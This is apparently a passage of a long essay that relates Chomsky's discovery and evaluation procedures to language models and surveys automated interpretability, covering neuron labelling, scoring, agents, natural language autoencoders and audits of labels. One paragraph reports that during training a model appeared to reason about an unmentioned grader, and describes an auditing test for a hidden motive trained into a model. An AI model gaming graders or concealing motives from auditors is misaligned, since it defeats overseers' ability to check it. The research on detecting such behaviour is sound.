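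### The evaluation procedure Chomsky asked for

If linguists replaced discovery procedures with evaluation procedures, it would matter whether anyone could provide an evaluation procedure. In 1957 Chomsky said that a rigorous account of simplicity was possible but beyond the scope of his book. He returned to the subject in chapter 1, section 7 of *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965).

He first rejected the idea that everyone already knows what "simple" means. Linguists have to find the right measure by investigation, much as physicists determine the value of a constant. They take languages for which they have both a sample of sentences and a grammar that correctly describes what speakers know, and look for a measure that would select that grammar, given the sample. Different measures lead to different predictions about how learners will understand new sentences, so a proposed measure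 can be wrong.

His main example is the English auxiliary. A verb phrase must have a tense, and it may also have a modal such as "may", a perfect such as "has eaten", and a progressive such as "is eating", in that order. This gives eight combinations, from "eats" to "may have been eating". Written out separately, the eight rules use twenty symbols. With parentheses to mark optional elements, one rule with four symbols is enough:

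Auxiliary → Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive)

Chomsky then made up another list that also takes twenty symbols. It contains the four elements in their usual order, the three orders produced by repeatedly moving the first element to the end, and two shorter combinations. This pattern is regular, but parentheses can't shorten it. A different notation could shorten the second list and leave the first one long. Grammar length therefore means little until linguists choose a notation, and that choice amounts to a claim about which patterns people look for when they learn a language. The usual notation implies that a child who hears "yesterday John arrived" and "John arrived yesterday" will not conclude that "arrived yesterday John" is also English.

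Chomsky also insisted that the measure can only compare grammars written within the same general theory. It can't show, for instance, whether the rules of a grammar should apply in a fixed order, because theories with and without ordered rules would each need their own measure. To answer that question, linguists have to find out which theory can state the real regularities of human languages.

Chomsky acknowledged that he knew of only one attempt to evaluate a fairly full and complex part of a grammar, his own from 1951. He showed that exchanging any two neighbouring rules made the grammar worse, so he called it a "local maximum". He had not investigated larger changes, so a very different grammar might have scored better. He considered the work on sound systems more convincing. It describes sounds by features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and counts the features in each rule.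 A rule that applies to *p*, *t* and *k* needs few features because these sounds have a lot in common, so the measure favours rules about natural groups. But it gives absurd results if the grammar may also use ordinary phoneme symbols, because a rule about *p* alone then needs only one symbol.

By 1965, Chomsky had a worked-out idea of what an evaluation procedure should be, and some successful fragments. He did not have a practical method for deciding which of any two grammars of English was better, and he had not yet compared the kinds of theory in the way that was supposed to test his 1957 judgment. He now thought it more promising to restrict the grammars that the theory allows than to improve the evaluation measure. If the theory allowed few enough grammars, only one might fit the data, and there would be nothing left to evaluate. Lin describes how the search for such restrictions, under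 the name of universal grammar, became almost the whole of Chomsky's programme. This history weakens the argument that linguists should prefer evaluation procedures as the more attainable goal, although it does not make discovery procedures more plausible.

### Replies on behalf of the structuralists

If Ryckman's dissertation is right about what the structuralists were doing, Chomsky misdescribed his predecessors. But Chomsky's argument is about whether a discovery procedure is a reasonable goal, so it still applies to anyone who adopts that goal, as he once did.

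Lin's reply is more ambitious, arguing that Chomsky's case rests on a fundamental error and that Harris's grammar is quite adequate without Chomsky's later revisions. Lin also notes that if linguists have to choose between several evaluation measures, they seem to need a procedure for evaluating evaluation procedures, and then another for evaluating that one. Lin thinks Chomsky escapes this regress because he has a criterion for choosing the measure, namely that it should favour significant generalisations about language. But someone still has to judge which generalisations are significant.

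Lin's defence of discovery procedures as a way to learn about the mind is partly compatible with Chomsky's position. Chomsky agreed that procedures can be useful, and said in 1958 that a general mechanical procedure for constructing grammars would be "a major achievement" that would help explain how people learn languages. To refute him, a defender would have to produce a discovery procedure that works, or at least show that one is likely.

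### Language models as discovery procedures

Some researchers think that language models now provide the missing example. Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* (2023), compares them to "automated linguists" that search a huge range of possible theories for the one that best predicts the text. He illustrates the idea with a physicist who does not know whether a force weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one formula that covers both possibilities:

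$$F(r,\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

If the measurements fit best when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the force weakens with the square of the distance. The physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting a number. Piantadosi argues that training a language model does the same thing with billions of numbers, and that the fitted model is a theory of the language.

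In Chomsky's terms, training combines an evaluation measure with a way of searching. The measure is how well the model predicts the next word. To search, the training program calculates how to adjust all the model's numbers slightly so that the error falls fastest, and repeats this many times, rather than going through the possibilities one by one, as in the example of listing grammars by length. This may not find the best solution, but it is practical, and linguists had nothing comparable in 1957. Language models therefore show that a mechanical method can get from a corpus to a system that produces fluent new sentences, which Chomsky's arguments gave no reason to expect.

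It is less clear that the result is a grammar. Chomsky defined a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others, whereas a language model gives every string some probability. He had argued that probability was no guide to grammar, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order were equally unlikely to have occurred. Piantadosi cites research going back to 2000 in which statistical models distinguish the two, so the argument fails as Chomsky stated it. But a long, unusual grammatical sentence can still be much less probable than a short ungrammatical one.

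Grammars also describe how sentences are put together. Portelance and Jasbi use the phrase "pancakes or bacon and eggs", which has two possible structures. One offers a choice between pancakes alone and bacon with eggs, and the other offers eggs with either pancakes or bacon. A model might predict the phrase perfectly without giving a linguist any way to see which structure it uses, if it uses either. Portelance and Jasbi reply that a network can contain this information even though the probability of the string does not reveal it. Linguists would still need a way to extract it.

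The linguist Katzir (2026) replies to such claims that science aims to explain things, and that approximating surface frequencies is a different goal. A law can hold even when other factors hide its effects on the surface, so a system that imitates the surface very well may not have isolated the law. Katzir gives one way of stating what a good explanation is:

$$\arg\min_{H}\; |H| + |D:H|$$

Here $|H|$ is the length of the hypothesis, and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data when described using the hypothesis. The best hypothesis minimizes the total.

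Suppose a language has 8 subjects, 16 verbs and 8 objects, and every sentence is a subject, a verb and an object in that order. A grammar that states this allows 1,024 sentences, so specifying one takes 10 bits. A looser grammar that allows any three of the 32 words in any order needs 15 bits per sentence. Say the first grammar takes 300 bits to write down and the second takes 200. For a corpus of a thousand sentences, the grammar and corpus together take 10,300 bits with the first grammar and 15,200 with the second. For a corpus of ten sentences, the totals are 400 and 350. The looser grammar now gives the shorter total, because the first saves only 50 bits on the sentences and takes 100 more to write down.

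This is an evaluation procedure in Chomsky's sense, and it has the weakness he identified in 1965, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the notation. Piantadosi does not reject this way of thinking. He points out that maximizing the probability of the data is the same as minimizing the length of its description, which corresponds to Katzir's second term. Ordinary training on text reduces that term but doesn't directly penalize the length of the hypothesis, which in a large model consists of billions of numbers.

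Piantadosi concedes that nobody yet knows how the models work, but replies that a scientific theory need not be easy to understand and that language, like the stock market, may have no simple description. This may be true, but Chomsky wanted linguistic theory to help people choose between grammars that state laws about phonemes, morphemes and phrases. A linguist can look at "take + past" and see what it predicts about "shake". Even if a trained network contains something equivalent, the linguist still has to find it. The physicist had only one number to interpret, and its meaning was clear from the start.

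The amount of text is a further limitation. Piantadosi estimates that language models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears, and critics often use this to argue that the models are poor models of learning. Chomsky's question was about linguists, so the amount of text a linguist has matters more than the amount a child hears. Piantadosi cites evidence that a model can learn most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million words. English has far more text than that, but a structuralist working from recordings of a previously undescribed language had far less.

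Portelance and Jasbi put more hope in a different kind of neural network, the grammar induction model. It learns explicit categories and the probabilities of rules for combining them, so its output looks much more like a grammar a linguist could read, but its designer has to make more assumptions, such as what form the rules take. Chomsky would not have objected to that in principle, since he wanted the general theory to specify the form of grammars. Such a model comes closer to his definition of a discovery procedure, although Portelance and Jasbi say only that its grammars may come to match what speakers know.

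In *Toward a Discovery Procedure*, a talk given almost seventy years after Chomsky's book, the linguist Yang suggests that a discovery procedure "may be within sight" if linguists stop looking for the best grammar and accept one that is merely adequate. Yang rejects the idea that a learner should look for the most probable, compact or accurate hypothesis, which rules out both Katzir's measure and the standard way of training language models. The talk's examples come from word endings, recursive structures and restrictions on how speakers can form questions, so the proposal is so far a plan for discovering parts of a grammar.

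## How a language model labels a neuron or a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The layers they studied contain 307,200 neurons, too many for people to inspect, so they used GPT-4 to label them. Researchers have since replaced every part of their pipeline, but most newer methods still propose a label and then score it.

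### Explain, simulate, score

The first step is to find out when a neuron is active. The team ran 60,000 passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five passages with the highest activations. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the explainer, GPT-4, received these passages as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one and wrote a short label.

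The simulator, also GPT-4, then received the label and some new passages without the real activations. It used the label to predict the activation at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, write as an average of products. For a passage of $T$ tokens it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_t-\bar a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{s_t-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

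Here $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the predicted one. The bars are averages and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and close to 0 if the predictions are useless.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The activations below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

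| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| won't | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| but | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| will | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.59** | **0.97** |

The longer label scores higher because of the second "stop". If the passage had been "The bus won't stop here so run faster", with the same real activations, both labels would have scored 0.97. The result therefore depends on the test passages. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that, for this reason, Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages with high activations.

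They had a more direct test too, which they called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's predictions change:

$$1-\frac{\text{change with simulated activations}}{\text{change with the neuron fixed at its average}}$$

A perfect label scores 1, and a label that is no more useful than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation and checked that it was a reasonable substitute.

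Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labeling only partly explains the low scores, because no short label can accurately describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. In one layer, neurons scored 0.147 on average, but when the team searched the same layer for directions that were easier to label, the average rose to 0.718.

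The labels also depend on choices made by the people who build the pipeline. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain passage, followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This cut the length of the prompt by more than half. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it also raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but with GPT-4 it made no significant difference. Oikarinen and Weng object to using the same model as explainer and simulator, because a label based on a mistaken understanding of a concept can still score well if the simulator makes the same mistake.

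### Cheaper scores

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) adapted the pipeline to SAE features. For each feature, they prompt the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with 40 short passages in which the active tokens are marked. They estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. At that rate, labels for the 294,912 features of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs would cost about $59.

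Scoring labels by simulation would cost 180 times as much as writing them with the same model. Paulo and colleagues pointed out that an SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so a label mainly has to predict whether the feature is active at all. They therefore replaced the simulator with a judge that answers yes-or-no questions.

In detection, the judge reads a label and a set of whole passages, and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. Suppose there are four passages:

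- They won't stop talking.
- Don't stop now.
- The bus will stop here.
- It rained on Tuesday.

The first two passages activate the feature. With the label "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, the judge picks the first three passages. It finds every activating passage (a recall of 1), but only two of its three choices are right (a precision of 2/3). With the label "'stop' after 'don't'", the judge picks only the second passage, which gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2 because the label is too narrow. Both errors lower a label's detection score.

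Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The judge gets passages with some tokens marked and evaluates whether the marks are in the right places. A label such as "refusals to stop" might pass detection but fail fuzzing, because it doesn't specify whether to mark "stop" or "won't". A label that names the right token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection costs about 30 times as much as writing the labels, and fuzzing costs slightly more than detection. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing scores matched the ratings most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Simulation, which costs more than either test, reached 0.60, and detection reached 0.59.

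Someone still has to choose which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that the passages that activate a feature most strongly lead to concise labels that miss much of its weaker activity, while passages from the whole range of activations can lead to labels that are too vague. Harris had to make a similar choice about which surroundings should define a word class.

### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

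The labels discussed so far describe only what activates a feature, not how it affects the network's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example where both matter. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the network produce more words connected with war. A reader who knows both facts can guess that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

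They tried two ways of finding the second fact. In the first, which they call VocabProj, they multiply the feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the network uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is the network's usual rescaling step. The largest numbers in $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the smallest to the ones it suppresses. An explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label, without needing any passages. The second method, TokenChange, runs the network on 32 short random passages with and without the feature amplified, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

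To test these labels, the researchers had the network write text while they amplified the feature, then did the same for two other features. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For features from one set of SAEs, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating passages and 57% of the time with VocabProj labels. Labels based on activating passages described inputs better, and an explainer usually did better on both tests when it received both kinds of evidence than when it received only one.

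Labels based on effects are particularly useful when there are no activating passages to read. Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in one large SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output of such "dead" features to guess what text might activate them, and for some features they found text that did.

### Agents that revise a label

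The older design still produces labels on a large scale. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website where researchers browse neurons and features, announced in November that it covered 8.6 million neurons from nine models and had 1.3 million community explanations. But an explainer that writes one label and stops gets no feedback that could show the label is wrong.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that tests its own labels. GPT-5 reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes four possible labels. For each label, it writes a new text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the network and checks the activations. It can then accept the label, reject it, refine it, or keep it for now and try another text. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English contractions with "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation,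 and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Harris did much the same when he tried out "older fellow" on an informant.

Han and colleagues measured how often text written from a label activated the feature. In one layer of a 20-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels to 0.67 for their own. Their system chooses labels for their ability to produce activating text, so a large gain is unsurprising. Predicting activations on other text is a more independent test, and on it the score in the same layer rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The gain on this second test was 0.02 or less in three of the twelve layers they tested, all three in Qwen3-4B. They tested only ten features per layer.

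Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) added controls in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each label, their agent writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not. It ranks the competing labels by seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and then revises them. For one feature, the agent revised a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French in that setting.

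A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Chance alone could produce high percentages here. The agent could make up to four rounds of revisions, and if a run ends with the original label and four revisions, a random pick would be a revision 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that revision can help.

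When no single label fits a feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent reports the competing labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for several labels from the start. It writes a deliberately broad description of a neuron, splits it into simple conditions, groups similar conditions and refines one label for each group. It found four to six groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two to three in two smaller models. Refinement raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. But each label has to predict only the activations in its own group, which is easier than describing the whole neuron, and the number of groups depends on how the system decides that two conditions are similar.

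### Models that explain their own activations

A network might also describe its own features without an outside explainer. To test this, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (trained it further on a narrower task). They inserted a feature's direction where the model normally receives a word, asked what kind of text activates the feature, and trained the model to reply with the existing Neuronpedia label.

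Li and colleagues then tested the model on 1,550 features left out of its training. A judge rated the similarity of the new labels to Neuronpedia's at 76 out of 100. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 59, so the model had learned to do more than copy. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model with the same training, scored 70 on the Llama features. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, though an earlier Llama model did equally well.

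This approach is fast once the model is trained, but the training labels came from the older pipeline, and a model trained to imitate them can learn their mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore also used a simulator to score the labels. The new labels scored 45 out of 100 and Neuronpedia's own scored 43, so the trained model roughly matched the labels it learned from, which were not very good.

Activation oracles are more flexible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as models that take an activation and answer any question about it in ordinary language. Researchers train them on activations for which they already know some answers, for example because an instruction at the start of the conversation determined those answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM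 Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by ten percent. A question can also suggest its own answer.

### From an activation straight to text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted descriptions that needed neither a question nor a known answer. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) is like an SAE that uses English in place of a list of features. One copy of the network, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

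$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to better reconstructions.

A feature label is supposed to hold wherever the feature is active, whereas an NLA describes everything it can about one activation at one token. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the network's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme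 to "mouse" or "house".

The formula does not require $z$ to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstructions continued to improve. The team prevented this by first training the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text leading up to an activation and guessed what a language model would be thinking at that point. They admit that this introduces unknown biases. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

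The descriptions contain false statements. Some quote sentences that were never in the text. Researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about what the model was thinking. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that a verbaliser which starts as a copy of the network has the same background knowledge, so a description may come from the verbaliser's own reasoning and not from the activation. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across tokens in NLA descriptions and try to confirm important findings by other means.

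Despite these problems, Anthropic now uses NLAs to help check new models before release. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA can usually describe lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without further training, which saves money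 when a laboratory has many versions to check.

The table compares the methods. The dollar amounts are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3.1 70B, and the last row uses Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' figures for a 27-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and simulate | Strong passages for one neuron | A label and a correlation | $36,000 to score a million features |
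| Detection or fuzzing | A label and 100 passages | Yes-or-no answers | $5,880 or $6,760 to score a million features |
| Output-based labelling | A feature's direction | A label | One matrix multiplication or a few runs, plus the explainer |
| Revising agents | Strong passages and access to the network | Tested labels | Repeated model calls for every feature |
| Self-explaining model | A feature's direction | A label | Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labels |
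| Activation oracle | An activation and a question | An answer | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers |
| NLA | One activation | A few short paragraphs | 1.5 days of training on 16 H100 chips, then about 500 tokens per activation |

### The pipeline in Chomsky's terms

The explainer writes a label for any set of passages, with no guarantee that the label is right. It therefore takes the place of the linguist's guesswork and is none of Chomsky's three procedures. Scoring is an evaluation procedure. It ranks the longer label above "the word 'stop'", regardless of who wrote them.

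Even a score of 0.97 does not show that a label is the best one, so the score is not a decision procedure. Han and colleagues' system does not decide this either. When it accepts a label, that means only that the test text activated the feature as predicted, and another label might have done better.

As with grammars, scoring every possible label is possible in principle but impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10<sup>40</sup> ten-word sequences and detection costs about half a cent per label. The explainer makes the search manageable by suggesting a few plausible candidates. Agents that revise labels use the results to choose the next candidate, which brings the pipeline closer to a discovery procedure, but they can still get stuck at a local maximum, as Chomsky may have done with his 1951 grammar.

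Chomsky let linguists get their grammars from anywhere, provided they had an objective way to compare them. GPT-4 is as legitimate a source of guesses as intuition, so his objection to discovery procedures doesn't apply to the pipeline as a whole. It does apply to anyone who trusts a label because an automatic process produced it, since an automatic rule can also give wrong results, such as dividing "readable" into "rea-dab-le".

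When a model guesses the labels, the quality of the result depends heavily on the score, and Chomsky's 1965 advice becomes more useful than his 1957 argument. He wanted linguists to test a measure on languages whose correct grammar they already knew. Bills and colleagues made a similar test for neurons, a set of "puzzles" with artificial activations designed to fit a known label. Lee and colleagues used 19 of these puzzles to compare explainer prompts. Researchers could also use them to test a score, by checking whether the known label scores higher than rival labels.

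Bazzani and Mossing ran a test of this kind on NLAs, where reconstruction is the measure. They used the NLA's descriptions to answer questions with known answers, such as when the author of a passage was writing. Every result improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating passages and for identifying the techniques behind answers to mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser was dropping information that an auditor would have wanted but that contributed little to reconstruction.

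## What a label's score does and does not show

Bills and colleagues took a score of 0.8 or more to mean that a label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Few labels in GPT-2 XL scored that well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the labels of 300 neurons drawn at random from the about 1,700 that did (OpenAI's summary had put the number at just over 1,000). Their audit therefore covers the labels that users had most reason to trust.

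### An audit of the best labels

Huang and colleagues read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and on nothing else. They tested each part of this claim with its own set of sentences. For the first part, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the label covered it. They then checked the sentences by hand and removed the mistakes.

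On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fitted its label (a precision of 0.64), and the label covered half of the strings that activated the neuron (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired neurons with labels at random. GPT-4's labels captured something real about these neurons, but anyone who relied on them would often have been wrong.

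GPT-4 labeled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron responded to days only when they came after "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Harris would have looked at what surrounds these words, whereas GPT-4 named a meaning that some of them share. Another neuron, labeled as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. The researchers read 100 labels that had missed some of their neurons' activity, and in at least six cases the neuron also responded to the opposite of its label. More often, the neuron was active on unrelated text that formed a coherent group of its own, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

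The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher original score was no sign of a better label. All 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so a label that scores 0.9 may still be better than one that scores 0.1. But the original score could not rank the labels people would most want to use. The audit was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero and GPT-4 had seen only the five strongest passages for each neuron, so some of the activity the labels missed was probably weak.

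A label can describe a neuron's activity correctly even if the neuron has no influence on the network's behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested for influence by patching. In their example, a network completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests on numbers, verbs, places and other concepts, and found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

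Changing many neurons together had an effect, so the researchers compared ways of choosing which ones to change. Changing neurons with high-scoring labels for the right concept worked about as well as changing neurons picked at random, except on some tasks with numbers. Changing neurons whose measured activity followed the concept worked much better. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered. They may still describe the neurons' activity correctly, but this result is a good reason not to use them to decide which neurons to edit.

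### Why ten passages miss the error

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a high score by imagining a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. The original score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest passages all contain "2000", and the label predicts those activations correctly. The error can show up only if "2001" appears somewhere in the sample. If a fraction $q$ of all passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

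$$1-(1-q)^5\approx 5q$$

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, that is about 0.5%, so the label gets a perfect score in roughly 199 tests out of 200. A researcher would need about 700 random passages for an even chance of seeing "2001" once. (The calculation ignores the possibility that a passage about 2000 also mentions 2001, which would make the error easier to catch.)

Even if one random passage revealed the error, the label's score would fall only slightly. Suppose that each of the five strongest passages contains "2000" once, always with the same activation, and that one random passage contains "2001". The simulator then predicts six activations, of which five are real, and the correlation falls to about 0.91, which would still place the label among the best in the collection.

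Another weakness of these passages is that a simulator can earn a good deal of credit by telling two kinds of passages apart, even if it cannot predict which words within them activate the neuron. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 neurons from the original release and found that GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity throughout the five strongest passages and none elsewhere averaged 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it did not know which passages were the strongest.

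Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for measures that avoid such problems. Their example uses a neuron that is active on pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the table, overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
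|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only overlap picks out "pet". The researchers turned this into two general tests. They made correct labels too narrow by removing half the inputs each label covered, or too broad by adding extra inputs, and checked whether the score fell. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including overlap, F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation computed on a mixture of the strongest passages and random ones, as in the original pipeline, failed. These tests are another way to follow Chomsky's 1965 advice on checking a measure.

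### Audits of newer labels

Explainers have improved since 2023, and researchers now mostly label SAE features, which should be easier to describe than neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features respond reliably to what they seem to represent. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it, without a label, and had the model write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know each text's source judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original passages, and gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate it, so the quality of the texts does not explain the failures.

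A failure rate of six percent is low compared with what Huang and colleagues found, but the study covered the easier features. It kept 2,061 of 10,000 features after dropping those that were rarely active or that often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passage. It also tested features, not labels. When the researchers added automatically written labels to the prompt, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

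Other recent work also finds labels that are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned labels into regular expressions (exact search patterns for text). About half matched the feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Text written from that label did not activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as third-person singular verbs responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* uses these cases to promote a better explainer, so they illustrate the kinds of errors that occur but not how common they are.

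None of these studies is similar enough to Huang and colleagues' audit for a direct comparison. They suggest that many SAE feature labels are accurate, but that a high score does not show which ones are.

### Scores that disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with several methods. Fuzzing and simulation ranked the labels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between detection and simulation was only 0.44. They also looked at individual features that the methods scored very differently. The embedding score in the table compares numerical summaries of the label and of each passage, without using a judge.

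| Label, shortened | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Verbs linking a subject to further information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

The scales differ, since guessing scores about 0.5 on every method here except simulation, where it scores about 0. Even so, 0.97 is nearly perfect and 0.19 is poor. The label in the first row describes web addresses that contain a request for specific data. In fuzzing, the judge mostly had to choose between marks on a web address and marks on something else, which is easy with this label. The simulator had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature, but the label doesn't specify them.

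In the second row, the feature was active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". The judge could see that the label fitted the word when it was marked. Without the mark, the label could apply to almost any sentence, and the judge did slightly worse than chance. Both scores in each row can therefore be accurate, because they measure different things. Reporting only one of them as the quality of the label is a problem.

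Scores can also change when researchers repeat the same test, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). They varied the corpus, the random choice of passages, the explainer and the wording of the label, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

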